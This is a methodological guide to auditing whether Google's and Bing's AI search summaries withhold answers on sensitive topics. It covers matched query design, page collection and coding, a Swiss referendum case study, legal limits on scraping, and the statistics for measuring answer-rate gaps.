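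Both queries in a pair should be questions or both should be keywords, since Xu and colleagues found overviews on 64.7 percent of questions and 9.5 percent of other queries. The two should also be the same length, because among queries that were not questions, the rate rose from 3.4 percent at two words to 38.7 percent at six or more. If one query uses "Joe Biden", for example, the other should use "Donald Trump" rather than "Trump". Punctuation should match too, because Grossman and colleagues found that edits as small as a contraction or a missing question mark changed which sources overviews cited.

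Language can change the result as much as the subject does. *In Generative AI we Trust* (2023) found that the two chatbots it tested more often failed to answer in Ukrainian and Russian than in English. The pattern also varies by company. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, models from Mistral and DeepSeek refused most often in Arabic, while Claude and GPT refused more often in Chinese. A French query about a French politician is therefore a poor match for an English query about an American one. Auditors comparing languages should translate the whole set of queries and treat language as a separate comparison.

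News volume is the hardest factor to equalise. Grossman and colleagues found overviews on 4.8 percent of searches that had begun trending within the past five days and on 12.7 percent of older ones. Searches about a politician whose health is in the headlines may therefore show fewer overviews just because the topic is in the news. The auditor can count the past week's headlines that mention each name and condition, choose comparison people with similar counts, and repeat the test once coverage has fallen.

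### A small example

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether Google treats questions about politicians' health differently according to party or office. The auditor picks two sitting and two former heads of government from each side of politics, and four well-known people of similar age outside politics. The queries cover dementia, Parkinson's disease, heart disease and hearing loss.

| Part | Wording | Queries |
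|---|---|---|
| Test queries | "does [NAME] show signs of [CONDITION]"; "is [NAME] being treated for [CONDITION]"; "[NAME] [CONDITION] symptoms" | 12 × 4 × 3 = 144 |
| Name controls | "what is [NAME] known for" | 12 |
| Condition controls | "what are the early signs of [CONDITION]" | 4 |
| Everyday controls | "how does a refrigerator keep food cold" and similar | 8 |

The control queries are harmless questions that should almost always get an answer. Even the template about members of Congress fell short of a 100 percent answer rate. If the everyday controls fail, the fault probably lies in the auditor's software or connection. If only the controls for one name fail over repeated runs, the name itself may be blocked. If the condition controls fail, the cause may be general caution about health.

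Suppose, with invented numbers, that the 48 queries about sitting leaders get 12 answers and the 48 about former leaders get 30. *D* is 12/48 − 30/48, or −37.5 percentage points. If queries about left-wing and right-wing leaders each get 21 answers out of 48, *D* for party is zero. The auditor then rejects the claim about party but keeps the claim about office. If queries about people outside politics also get 30 answers, a general rule against discussing living people's health is an unlikely explanation. The auditor should still check each leader separately, because one leader with no answers could account for much of the gap.

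*A Comparison of Search Censorship in China* (2023), from the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, describes a cleverer kind of control, queries called truisms that researchers built for each search platform. As MediaPost's *Concerns Mount Over Search Engine Censorship* explains, a truism wraps the words under test in search operators, such as one that asks for pages containing either of two strings. The query returns many results if the platform doesn't censor it and none if it does. No known operator forces Google to show an AI overview, so auditors of AI answers need separate control queries.

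It also helps to include a few nonsense queries, which should never get an answer, to check whether a block still looks different from an empty result. The Markup's *How We Discovered Google’s Hate Blocklist for Ad Placements on YouTube* (2021) reports that Google's tool at first responded differently to blocked terms and terms with no relevant videos. After the reporters contacted Google, newly blocked words returned the same response as gibberish.

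### Explicit and dangerous topics

An audit that avoids drugs, weapons, sex and self-harm leaves much of Google's policy on sensitive topics untested. Auditors can cover these subjects by asking harmless, general questions whose answers are lawful to publish and might appear in a school encyclopedia, such as "why are nerve agents banned" or "how does naloxone reverse an opioid overdose". They should not ask for instructions, quantities, suppliers or images, or pretend to be someone in crisis.

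Each of these queries needs a harmless control query of the same form and length. "Why are plastic straws banned" could be the control for the query about nerve agents, and "how does adrenaline reverse an allergic reaction" for the one about overdose. Controls can also help show whether a filter responds to the meaning of a query or just to certain letters in it. The Markup found that Google's advertising tool blocked any search containing the letters "sex", even in the middle of a word, so a question about the English county of Essex would be a good test for a similar fault.

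For these topics, the auditor should record only whether an answer appears. The answer rate doesn't require the text, and a yes-or-no record avoids building up a collection of AI-written material about weapons or self-harm. It also removes the temptation to keep rewording a question until the software produces more detail. Such queries can show whether Google withholds answers to harmless questions but not whether it blocks harmful ones, so a high answer rate is not evidence that its safeguards have failed.

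### Writing down the plan

The twelve names in the example make 66 pairs. Comparing each pair under four conditions and three wordings gives 792 comparisons. As with posted screenshots, some of these will show a mismatch by chance. To avoid mistaking chance mismatches for evidence, researchers can write down their hypotheses and exclusions before collecting any data and deposit a dated copy in a public registry.

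*Examining bias perpetuation in academic search engines* used numbered hypotheses, including one that results would differ between Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar. Panigutti and colleagues recommend stating the assumptions behind a study. For the health example, the plan would name the comparison by office as the main test, give the smallest gap that counts as meaningful, and set the date when collection ends. The auditor may still explore other patterns but should label them as ideas for a later test.

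Choosing which queries to exclude needs as much care as choosing hypotheses, because dropping a few can create or remove a gap. Allaham and Diakopoulos excluded about two thirds of their 1,325 questions on politics and health, mostly because they judged them irrelevant to the United States, and they found some of those judgements difficult. A written rule, applied by someone who hasn't seen any results, makes it harder to steer such choices.

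The plan must also define what counts as an answer. Xu and colleagues dropped the seven searches whose pages contained a hidden unavailability notice. That was reasonable in a study of what overviews contain, but those searches would be among the most valuable in an audit of missing answers. Hu and colleagues found 157 overviews that were present in a page's code but invisible to the user, and examined them separately from their main analysis. An audit should count such overviews as absent when calculating the answer rate, and note that the code contained them.

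Auditors should keep the registered query list private until collection ends and ask the company for comment only afterwards, because a company that knew the queries could change its responses to them. The Markup's reporters found that Google changed how it treated some religious phrases after they began discussing their findings with outside experts but before they contacted the company.

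## Collecting the pages and recording what appeared

After registering the plan, the auditor needs results pages that resemble those ordinary users see. Search companies try to keep automated visitors out, so the collection method affects what a missing answer can mean.

### Four ways to get results pages

| Route | Cost | Who may use it | How its pages may differ from a user's |
|---|---|---|---|
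| Automated browser | Programming, servers and, for several locations, paid proxies | Anyone, within the law and the site's terms | No account or search history; blocked or altered pages if the site detects it |
| Commercial results service | A fee, usually tied to the number of searches | Anyone who pays | The same risks, plus errors in the service's own software |
| Google's researcher interface | No fee mentioned; 1,000 searches a day | Students, research staff and faculty at degree-granting institutions | Signed-out view; some content may be missing |
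| Volunteers' browsers | Recruitment, software and privacy protection | Anyone with the volunteers' consent | Real users' pages, but volunteers may not be typical users |

An automated browser is a normal browser that a program operates. Xu and colleagues ran Chrome this way on rented Amazon servers in Virginia. Their crawler removed the flag that websites use to recognise an automated browser, typed each query one character at a time with random delays, and paused between actions. It did not try to solve CAPTCHAs. Writing such a crawler takes less work than it used to. For a 2026 study of a Swiss referendum, the watchdog organisation AlgorithmWatch CH wrote its crawlers with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, as Hertweck explains in *Restricted (Over)view*. With an automated browser, the auditor controls every step and can save the whole page, but has to deal with the site's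 defences without help.

A commercial results service runs searches for its customers. SerpApi, one of the best known, sends Google automated searches disguised as those of ordinary users and sells the results, according to Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026). Such a service can reach places where few research teams could run their own crawlers. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) used SerpApi to run 24,000 queries and collect 2.8 million results across 243 countries. However, the customer can't watch the browser. If Google redesigns the overview and the service's software no longer recognises it, the customer's data will show no overview. An auditor should therefore choose a service that also supplies the original page.

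Detection has become a more serious problem since about 11 September 2026, when Google began returning wrong results to companies that track websites' rankings. One of these companies, Nozzle, found wrong results on 8 percent of its pages (Rijo, 2026, *Google returns wrong results on 11% of DemandSphere's daily rank checks*). On 58.6 percent of those pages, the tracked website had dropped out of the top ten (Rijo, 2026, *Google feeds rank trackers swapped results on 8% of pages, Nozzle finds*). These figures concern ordinary results, not AI overviews, but a page with the wrong results can't show whether the query would have produced an overview. A month after the trouble began, many tools were still having problems (Schwartz, 2026, *Third-Party Google Rank Tracking Not Fully Working Now*). Tracking companies have had to develop ways to check for suspect pages and reprocess them (Southern,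 2026, *How Rank Trackers Say They Handle Suspect Google Results*).

Google's own interface for researchers avoids this problem because Google has approved the searches. Google's *Search Researcher Program* requires applicants to work or study at an accredited, degree-granting institution, intend to publish, and have no affiliation with Google. A newsroom or watchdog group would therefore need an academic partner. Once approved, the researcher's program sends Google the part of a search address that begins with "/search?", with optional country and language codes. Google returns the page's HTML, the code a browser uses to build the page. Google allows up to 1,000 requests in any 24-hour period, for non-commercial use only, according to its *Search Researcher Result API*.

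That limit is enough for a small audit but not for larger ones. The example audit of politicians' health had 168 queries, so a researcher could run the whole list five times a day, but Xu and colleagues averaged almost 1,400 searches a day. The limit has been stable, at least recently. GESIS's *Google Google Search Data Catalogue*, a log of changes to Google's instructions, still listed it as 1,000 in August 2026.

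Google describes the pages from the interface as "nearly the same" as those a browser receives. They reflect what a signed-out user would see, though a few third-party features may be missing. If a researcher opens a saved page in a browser, some images and any external JavaScript (code that the page loads from elsewhere) don't display, according to Google's *Get started with Search Researcher Result (SRR) API*. The instructions don't mention AI Overviews, and they list image, video, book and news searches as special modes, but not AI Mode. If Google adds an AI Overview with a script after the rest of the page has loaded, the HTML from the interface might not contain it. German researchers have already used the interface for an audit, but anyone planning another should first run control queries through both the interface and a normal browser and compare the answer rates.

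Using the interface also means giving up secrecy, because each request carries the project's identification number and Google could see the full list of queries before the audit is over. An auditor who worries that Google might change its responses can run part of the list through another route and check whether the results agree.

Volunteers can install a browser extension that records the pages they see or runs the auditor's queries in the background. Only this method shows what people get when they are signed in, have a search history or belong to a product trial. It also suits questions about behaviour. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026), for example, used a field experiment to study how overviews affect visits to publishers' websites. Volunteers' own searches would rarely form the matched pairs needed to test for missing answers, so the extension should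 run both queries of a pair in each volunteer's browser. It should record only those queries, because a person's search history can reveal illnesses, debts and political views.

### Running the searches

The auditor fixes the device type, browser version, language, location and anything else besides the query that could change the page. Phones and desktop computers need separate results. Every search starts with a fresh browser profile that has no cookies, stored files or history, so that a search about one politician can't influence the next. The results then show what a new, signed-out visitor would see. Google may put each new profile in a different experiment, which is one reason to run each query more than once.

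Hu and colleagues ran their searches from an internet address in New York City. They repeated them from five places and found no significant differences in whether overviews appeared. A national audit of Google may therefore need only one location, but the auditor has to check this for each subject and country. *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (2026) describes a more careful arrangement, with five proxies in each of five European countries and three or four in each of fifteen US counties. A proxy is an intermediate computer that makes a search appear to come from its own location. Using several in one place shows how much results vary when the location stays the same, and a difference between places is meaningful only if it is larger than that variation.

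Next, the auditor runs a trial for a few days to find queries that don't work and pages the software misreads. The trial data should stay out of the main results.

In the main collection, the same machine runs the two queries of a pair back to back, in random order, so an outage, a new model or a wave of blocking is likely to affect both. The European election audit ran its English queries on 6 June 2024 and its local-language queries on 7 June, so any difference between the languages could have been due to the change of day. Control queries should be scattered among the pairs, because the platform may start blocking the crawler partway through the collection.

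The order in which an auditor runs the queries can create a false gap between groups. Suppose Google answers half the queries in each of two equally large groups, but 8 percent of all the pages, Nozzle's figure, are wrong and lack an overview. If the wrong pages are spread evenly, both measured answer rates fall from 50 to 46 percent and there is still no gap. If the auditor runs one group after the other and all the wrong pages fall in the second, they make up 16 percent of that group. Its measured rate falls to 42 percent while the first group's stays at 50, so the auditor reports a false gap of eight percentage points.

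The crawler must also wait for the page to finish loading, or it will record a slow overview as a missing one. Xu and colleagues waited until the page had made no network requests for half a second, then clicked "Show more" to expand each overview. The auditor should then save the complete HTML and a screenshot. The HTML can contain text that the browser hides, so the screenshot is needed to record what a person would have seen. The auditor should also record the query, time, location, browser version and number of attempts for each page.

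If a CAPTCHA or a connection error interrupts one search, both queries in the pair should go back in the queue so that they still run together. The auditor should never repeat a search just because a page loaded normally without an AI answer. Repeating only those searches would raise the answer rate, especially for queries that Google answers only some of the time.

The auditor then repeats the whole list of queries over at least a week or two, at different times of day. Xu and colleagues found overviews on 13.7 percent of searches overall, but on 22.3 percent on 16 March 2026, the day after the Oscars, and 32.1 percent on 2 April, when the Artemis II Moon mission was in the news. Their trending queries changed every day, so results from a fixed list would probably vary less, but a one-day audit could still fall on an unusual day.

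### Coding what appeared

Coding means assigning each saved page to a category under written rules. The coder, who may be a person or a program, first checks that the ordinary results match the query and its language. If they don't, the page is invalid and doesn't count towards the answer rate, but the auditor should report the number of invalid pages in each group. Every valid page then gets one of six codes.

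| Code | What is visible on the page |
|---|---|
| Answer | AI-written text that addresses at least part of the question |
| Unavailability notice | A message that no AI answer is available |
| Temporary failure | An error message, a request to try again, or an AI box that never finishes loading |
| Silence | A normal results page with no AI text and no message about it |
| Link list | In AI Mode, links without any AI-written text |
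| Deflection | AI-written text that only sends the user to links or an official site |

A reply counts as an answer if it addresses the question, even if it includes a warning or a crisis hotline. If someone asks who won the 2020 election and the reply refers them to official records instead of naming the winner, it counts as a deflection, even if it begins with a polite sentence about elections.

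An unavailability notice should not be coded as a withheld answer. In an Australian study of more than 17,000 results pages, the researcher Shir Weinbrand treated the notice as a separate outcome. Users can't tell from its wording whether reliable information was lacking, there was a technical problem or Google chose not to write a summary, according to ADM+S Centre's *Google AI search summaries vary across political and news searches, study finds* (2026).

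When a failure seems temporary, the auditor runs the pair again an hour later and keeps both records. An error that recurs for days on one query but never on the other is unlikely to be temporary. ChatGPT's message about "David Mayer" looked like an ordinary error, and users recognised it as a filter only because it appeared every time.

Hidden text needs its own column, separate from the six codes. Hu and colleagues wrote software that looked for the two page elements that mark an overview, then checked the styling and the parts that normally accompany a visible one. Some pages with a hidden overview displayed the unavailability notice and others displayed nothing. Such a page therefore gets the code "notice" or "silence", and a "yes" in the hidden-text column.

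Two people should code a random sample of pages separately, with extra pages from the rare categories. Where possible, someone should cover the name or topic first, so that the coders' expectations don't affect their decisions. The percentage of pages on which they agree is easy to calculate but can mislead when one code is very common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

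Here *p*ₒ is the share of pages on which the coders agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two coders each label 90 of 100 pages "silence" and 10 "notice", and agree on 90 pages. They would agree on 0.9² + 0.1², or 82 percent, of the pages by chance, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/0.18, or about 0.44. That score is poor, as it should be, because the coders agree on only five of the 10 pages each labeled "notice".

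Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that also works for three or more coders. Hu and colleagues got 0.98 when coders judged whether an answer was relevant, and 0.74 when three coders judged whether two answers contradicted each other. Agreement on the six codes should be closer to 0.98, since most of them depend on what is visible on the page. Coders are most likely to disagree about deflection. If agreement is low, the auditor should rewrite the rules and code a new sample.

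### The Swiss referendum study

On 14 June 2026, Swiss voters voted 55 to 45 percent against a proposal to keep the country's population below 10 million, mainly by restricting immigration. AlgorithmWatch CH and the University of Zurich had been recording what Google and Bing displayed about it since 13 April. Their crawlers ran each query from Zurich and Bern, twice a day.

The team started from 57 search terms, including the proposal's official name and the labels used by each side, such as "sustainability initiative" and "chaos initiative". They searched each term on its own and with seven endings ("summary", "arguments", "how to vote", "pro", "yes", "con" and "no"), which made 456 queries in German, French, Italian, Romansh and English. They compared the terms with Google Trends to make sure that people searched for them. Claude translated the Romansh queries and no native speaker checked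 them, so a low answer rate in Romansh could be due to odd wording.

The crawlers ran 192,976 searches, and 47,728 of them (24.7 percent) returned an AI summary. That average is misleading, because Google returned a summary for about half the queries, while Bing returned hardly any for most of the period. Swissinfo's *How Google's AI-generated overviews shape Swiss democracy* gives Google's rate as 43 percent, in a smaller set of just over 170,000 searches. The team had left out the opponents' label "termination initiative" to balance the wording of the two sides. On either figure, Google was clearly not withholding AI answers about a contested national vote. The study had no similar queries on another subject, so it is unknown whether Google was more cautious than usual.

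Bing at first returned summaries for about 80 percent of queries. Within days the rate fell to the low single digits, and at one point it was almost zero. If the team had saved only a yes or no for each search, its data would have suggested that Microsoft had stopped answering questions about a controversial vote two months before it took place, which a news story could plausibly have presented as suppression.

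The saved pages suggested a different cause. Bing was returning irrelevant results, some in Chinese or Arabic. A rule against AI answers on the referendum should have removed the summary but left the normal links. Hertweck thinks Microsoft may have detected the crawler, and the irrelevant links make this the most likely explanation. The team tried several ways to make the crawler less conspicuous, but none worked.

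Control queries would have exposed the problem even if the links had looked normal. All 456 queries were about the referendum, so the team had nothing to compare the drop with. Suppose the team had also asked Bing everyday questions, such as how a refrigerator works or how long to boil an egg, and Bing had at first answered 95 percent of them. If that rate had also dropped to almost zero, the referendum could not have been the reason. If it had stayed at 95 percent, a rule about the referendum would have been a serious possibility. A drop in both groups could still mean that Bing had withdrawn its summaries from everyone in Switzerland, so the next step would be to type a few queries by hand on an ordinary home connection.

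The fall also weakens the comparison between the two search engines. The team kept the data from its trial week because it included most of the Bing summaries. Bing's figures therefore come mainly from that week, when the queries were still changing, while Google's cover nine weeks.

Google caused a different problem by making small design changes to its results page. The crawler looked for citations in particular places in the HTML, so when Google moved them, the crawler recorded summaries with no citations. The team searched its data for these summaries, checked the saved HTML to see what had changed, and wrote scripts to extract the citations. It found a handful of such changes and recovered the citations each time. The team needed the saved pages to do this, because repeating a search shows only what the engine returns that day.

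The same fault would be harder to notice in an audit of missing answers, because a page without a summary looks normal, whereas a summary without citations looks wrong. If Google changed the part of the page that the crawler uses to recognise an overview, the crawler would start recording every answer as silence. Xu and colleagues reduced this risk by searching for the overview's icon next to the words "AI Overview", since Google often changes the underlying tags. An auditor should also check a few screenshots coded as silence against the software's result every day, and run any repaired software on all the saved pages, not only the ones that looked suspicious.

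The Swiss team also collected about 940,000 citations from the summaries, and 78 web addresses accounted for more than half of them. Seven people read the 638 most-cited links, which covered about 82 percent of all citations, and coded which proposal each was about and what position it took. A second person independently coded 178 of the links. The coders agreed on the proposal in 87 percent of cases, and in 83 percent of those they also agreed on the position. They therefore agreed on both for about 72 percent of the links, without any correction for chance. About a third of the sources were balanced, and more sources opposed the proposal than supported it. AlgorithmWatch CH warns that this does not show which way the summaries themselves leaned. In a separate analysis, the Zurich advertising agency Feinheit thought Google's overviews favoured the proposal's supporters.

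### Legal limits on automated collection

Google's main legal challenge to automated collection has so far failed, but no court has declared the practice lawful. In January 2025 Google introduced SearchGuard, a system for blocking automated searches, according to MediaPost's *Data Scraper Urges Judge To Throw Out Google Lawsuit*. That December it sued SerpApi for getting around SearchGuard. It sued under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law that forbids bypassing technical protections on copyrighted works.

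On 20 July 2026, Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the federal court for the Northern District of California dismissed all of Google's claims against SerpApi. She ruled that bypassing a block on public search results does not violate the DMCA when the results contain no copyrighted content, as Search Engine Journal's *Court Dismisses Google's DMCA Claims Against SerpApi* reports. She let Google refile only over the copyrighted images in its Knowledge Panels, the boxes of facts about a person or thing. Google filed a new complaint in August, which she dismissed on 9 November. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping*, notes that she did not rule on whether SerpApi's methods are legal. Google had until 30 November to amend its complaint again or lose the case for good. It is not yet clear whether it did so.

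Parts of the July ruling favour Google. The judge rejected SerpApi's argument that only copyright owners can sue under this law, according to Search Engine Journal. She also held that SearchGuard does not have to target only copyrighted material. But Google had not shown the terms of its image licences, so she could not conclude that the images' owners had authorised it to use SearchGuard on their behalf. A complaint that included those terms might get further.

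Reddit has already had more success in its own case against SerpApi. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) reports that the court treated SearchGuard as a control on access to content and refused to dismiss a claim that SerpApi supplied a means of bypassing it. An auditor who publishes a crawler designed to bypass SearchGuard may therefore face more legal risk than one who publishes only the results.

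Terms of service are a separate risk, because a website may treat automated collection as a breach of contract. In May 2024 a California court dismissed such claims by the social network X against Bright Data, a company that collects and sells public web data, but allowed X to amend them. Another court had ruled for Bright Data in a contract dispute that January. *California Court Issues Another Noteworthy Decision* (2024), by Proskauer, the law firm that represented Bright Data, describes both rulings. A company can also block an auditor's internet address or account without going to court.

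All these cases concern businesses that sell data in bulk, so they don't settle the position of a researcher who collects a few thousand pages and publishes answer rates. Google's researcher interface is the safest choice for those who qualify, since Google has agreed to the collection, though only under its own terms. Others can lower the risk by searching slowly, staying signed out, leaving CAPTCHAs unsolved and taking legal advice in the country where they work. In the EU, the Digital Services Act (DSA) also lets non-commercial researchers request some internal company data. The request goes to a national regulator, which assesses it first. AlgorithmWatch sent one about Google's overviews to the German regulator, as it describes in AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?*

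## Measuring the gap

Once every page has a code, the auditor can calculate *D*, the difference in answer rate between the sensitive queries and their twins, and estimate how much of it could be due to chance. This section uses an invented example throughout, in which an auditor has run 200 matched pairs, each with one query on a sensitive topic and one on a neutral topic. Only pages coded "answer" count as answers.

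| | Comparison query answered | Comparison query not answered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive query answered | 120 | 10 | 130 |
| Sensitive query not answered | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

The answer rate is 80 percent (160/200) for the comparison queries and 65 percent (130/200) for the sensitive ones, a gap of 15 percentage points.

### Testing the 50 pairs that disagree

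The gap comes entirely from the 50 pairs with only one answer. If the topic made no difference, the missing answer would be equally likely to be on either side of a pair. Each side would then be missing 25 answers on average, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of about 3.5. Here one side was missing 40, more than four standard deviations above 25.

McNemar's test expresses this as a single number. As before, *b* is the number of pairs in which only the sensitive query got an answer, and *c* is the number in which only its twin did:

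χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (10 − 40)² / 50 = 18

If the platform treated both topics alike, a value above 3.84 would occur about 5 percent of the time, and a value of 18 or more about 0.002 percent of the time. The second figure, usually written *p* ≈ 0.00002, is the p-value. It is not the probability that the platform treats the topics alike.

Statistical software offers several versions of the test, and the choice matters when few pairs disagree. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) gives the example of 21 children examined before and after a stem cell transplant. The result changed for eight of them, seven in the same direction. The formula above gives a p-value of 0.034 and the "exact conditional" version gives 0.070, so only the first is below the usual 0.05 threshold. Fagerland and colleagues advise against the exact conditional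 and "continuity-corrected" versions because both miss too many real differences. They recommend the "mid-*p*" version, which gives 0.039 here and never exceeded its stated error rate in the 9,595 scenarios they checked.

The test also shows that chance is unlikely to explain why Hu and colleagues got different results with "safe" and "unsafe". Even the least lopsided split their counts allow, 2 questions to 18, gives χ² = 12.8 and a p-value of about 0.0004.

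A p-value doesn't show how big the gap is, so the auditor also needs a confidence interval. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating it from the difference within each pair. A pair scores −1 if only the comparison query got an answer, +1 if only the sensitive one did, and 0 otherwise. The average score is −0.15. Its standard error, which measures how much the average would vary from one sample of pairs to another, is

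√[(50/200 − 0.15²) / 200] ≈ 0.034

The 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average, so it runs from about 8 to 22 points. If many auditors each drew a fresh sample of pairs and calculated an interval this way, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true gap. Ignoring the pairing and treating the queries as unrelated gives a wider interval, from 6 to 24 points.

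This interval applies to sensitive questions in general only if the 200 pairs are a fair sample of them. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, makes a similar distinction between an AI system's accuracy on a fixed set of questions and its accuracy on all questions of that kind. The second is harder to estimate precisely because a different sample of questions would have given a different result.

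### Answers that come and go

Some queries get an AI answer on one search but not on the next. The auditor should measure this variation before interpreting a gap. The easiest way is to run the 200 comparison queries twice and treat the two runs as matched pairs. The true gap between the runs is zero, so a significant one would point to a fault in the collection, such as a site that began blocking the crawler during the second run. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test of this kind, on two samples from the same model.

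Xu and colleagues measured flicker in AI Overviews using trending queries that came up again on a later day, which gave them 17,867 comparisons between one day's result and the next available one. In 95.92 percent of these, an overview was present both times or absent both times. That figure is high partly because most trending queries never got an overview. If overviews appeared on 13.7 percent of these searches, as in the study as a whole, about 16 percent of the comparisons included at least one overview, and in roughly a quarter of those the other search had none. Since the searches were on different days, some of the changes may be due to news or a new model instead of chance.

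The text of the overviews was far less stable. When both searches returned an overview, the wording was identical in only 0.06 percent of cases. Advice on how often to repeat a search usually concerns the content of answers, so it doesn't directly apply to testing whether an answer appears. *Don't Measure Once* (2026), for example, recommends at least seven runs per prompt per day for companies that track mentions of their brands.

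Random flicker creates disagreeing pairs in both directions, so it widens the interval without shifting the average gap. Repeating each query reduces this noise, and a formula adapted from Miller shows by how much:

variance of *D* = (ω² + 2σ²/*K*) / *n*

Here *n* is the number of pairs and *K* is the number of times the auditor runs each query. σ² is the average variance between runs of the same query, and ω² measures how much the true gap varies from pair to pair. Only the flicker term, which contains σ², shrinks as *K* grows.

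The flicker rate, the share of queries whose result changes between two runs, estimates 2σ². In the constructed example, the total in the brackets is about 0.23 when each query runs once. If the flicker rate is 4 percent, even repeating each query endlessly would narrow the interval only from ±6.6 to ±6.0 points. If it is 20 percent, running each query five times would narrow the interval to ±3.6 points.

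Auditors need to measure flicker on their own queries. *Ask Again* (2026), a study of the lists that AI search tools produce, found that a list's stability depended mostly on the individual prompt and was hard to predict from the prompt's topic or wording. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that the noise between repeated answers was usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions, which is a reason not to assume that flicker is low.

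When each query is run more than once, the auditor should calculate the share of runs in which it got an answer, then take the difference within each pair. McNemar's test no longer applies because these shares aren't yes-or-no results, but the interval still works. A common mistake is to treat five runs of 200 pairs as 1,000 pairs, which narrows the interval by more than half without adding any new questions.

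### Ten wordings are not ten topics

Suppose the 200 pairs come from 20 topics with ten wordings each. If Google has a rule about one of those topics, it may affect all ten wordings, so the tenth pair reveals little that the first nine didn't. Medical researchers have the same problem when they study patients from the same clinic. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in primary care patients with type 2 diabetes* gives the standard correction, called the design effect:

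design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

In the audit, *m* is the number of wordings per topic. The correlation ρ is the share of the variation that lies between topics instead of within them. It is 0 if results for wordings of the same topic are no more alike than results for wordings of different topics, and 1 if all wordings of a topic always give the same result. With ten wordings per topic and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The 200 pairs carry as much information as 200/3.7, or about 54, independent pairs.

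The gap is still 15 points, but the interval now runs from about 2 to 28. The p-value rises from 0.00002 to about 0.03, so the evidence for a gap is now fairly weak. Miller found effects of similar size in real tests of language models, where allowing for related questions made the standard error up to three times larger.

The auditor can account for the correlation with a program that resamples whole topics. It draws 20 topics at random, with replacement, from the 20 in the audit, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all ten wordings of each, calculates the gap, and repeats this several thousand times. The middle 95 percent of the results is the interval. With only 20 topics, the interval is still a rough estimate.

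Using more topics with fewer wordings each avoids much of the problem. A hundred topics with two wordings each also make 200 pairs, but with the same correlation they give about as much information as 154 independent pairs.

Queries about the same person can also form a cluster. In the earlier example of an audit of politicians' health, the 48 queries about sitting leaders covered only four people, and the 48 about former leaders covered another four. Even if all four sitting leaders had lower answer rates than all four former ones, chance alone would separate the two groups this completely, in either direction, once in 35 times. An auditor who wants to draw conclusions about the effect of holding office needs to include more leaders, because asking more questions about the same eight would not solve this problem.

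### When there are many comparisons

Xu and colleagues sorted their queries into 19 categories, which makes 171 pairs to compare. If Google treated all the categories alike, about 5 percent of these comparisons, or roughly nine, would still have a p-value below 0.05.

Small categories make this worse because their rates are less certain. The low rate for beauty and fashion is based on only five overviews in 142 searches. A simple test comparing it with the rate for politics gives a p-value of about 0.08, which would not be significant even if this were the only comparison made.

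The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 171 p-values would have to be below 0.05/171, or about 0.0003. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing language models, offers two less strict methods:

- Holm's method puts the p-values in order and compares the smallest with 0.05/171, the next with 0.05/170, and so on until one fails. It keeps the chance of even one false alarm at or below 5 percent.
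- The Benjamini–Hochberg method compares the *k*-th smallest p-value with 0.05 × *k*/171, finds the largest *k* that passes, and accepts everything up to that point. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the accepted results to 5 percent.

Holm's method suits an auditor who will accuse a company of treating particular topics differently, since a single false accusation could discredit the rest. Benjamini–Hochberg is better for choosing which topics to test again. With either method, the correction has to cover every comparison the auditor made, including unpublished ones. If the registered plan specifies one main test, that test can keep the 0.05 threshold.

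The constructed gap would remain statistically significant after a correction for 171 tests if its p-value really were 0.00002, but it would not once the p-value is adjusted for related wordings.

### How many pairs to run

The number of pairs depends on the smallest gap worth finding, δ, and on the share of pairs expected to disagree, ψ. Auditors usually aim for 80 percent power, meaning that if the gap is real, the test will detect it four times out of five. For McNemar's test with a threshold of 0.05, the number of pairs is

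*n* = [1.96√ψ + 0.84√(ψ − δ²)]² / δ²

If a quarter of the pairs disagree and the gap is 10 points, *n* is 194. The table gives the number of pairs for other values.

| Pairs that disagree | 5-point gap | 10-point gap | 20-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 312 | 77 | Impossible |
| 25% | 783 | 194 | 47 |
| 40% | 1,254 | 312 | 77 |

Halving the gap to be detected roughly quadruples the number of pairs needed. One combination is marked "impossible" because the gap can't be larger than the share of pairs that disagree. The auditor can estimate that share from the trial run. The *power pairedproportions* command in Stata, a widely used statistics package, can calculate the number of pairs needed. *Statistical Power in Experimental Audit Studies* (Vuolo, Uggen and Lageson, 2016) explains this kind of calculation for matched tests of employers, using data on how a misdemeanour arrest record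 affects job applicants.

These figures assume independent pairs. With ten wordings per topic and a correlation of 0.3 between them, the auditor needs 3.7 times as many pairs, or 718 instead of 194, spread over 72 topics. With two wordings per topic, 253 pairs are enough, but they must cover 127 topics. The ten-wording design is less efficient but tempting, because writing more wordings is easier than researching more topics.

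### A query that never gets an answer

If a single query, such as one about a president's health, gets no answer in 30 tries, its true answer rate could still be above zero. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the "rule of three" for drug trials in which no patient had a particular side effect. The rule puts the upper 95 percent confidence limit at 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of tries, so the limit for 30 tries is 10 percent.

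The rule comes from the probability that a query with answer rate *r* gets no answer in *n* independent tries, which is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for *r* gives 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large. For 30 tries the precise limit is 9.5 percent. For three tries, about as many as a reporter on deadline might make, it is 63 percent, so the platform could be answering the query more than half the time.

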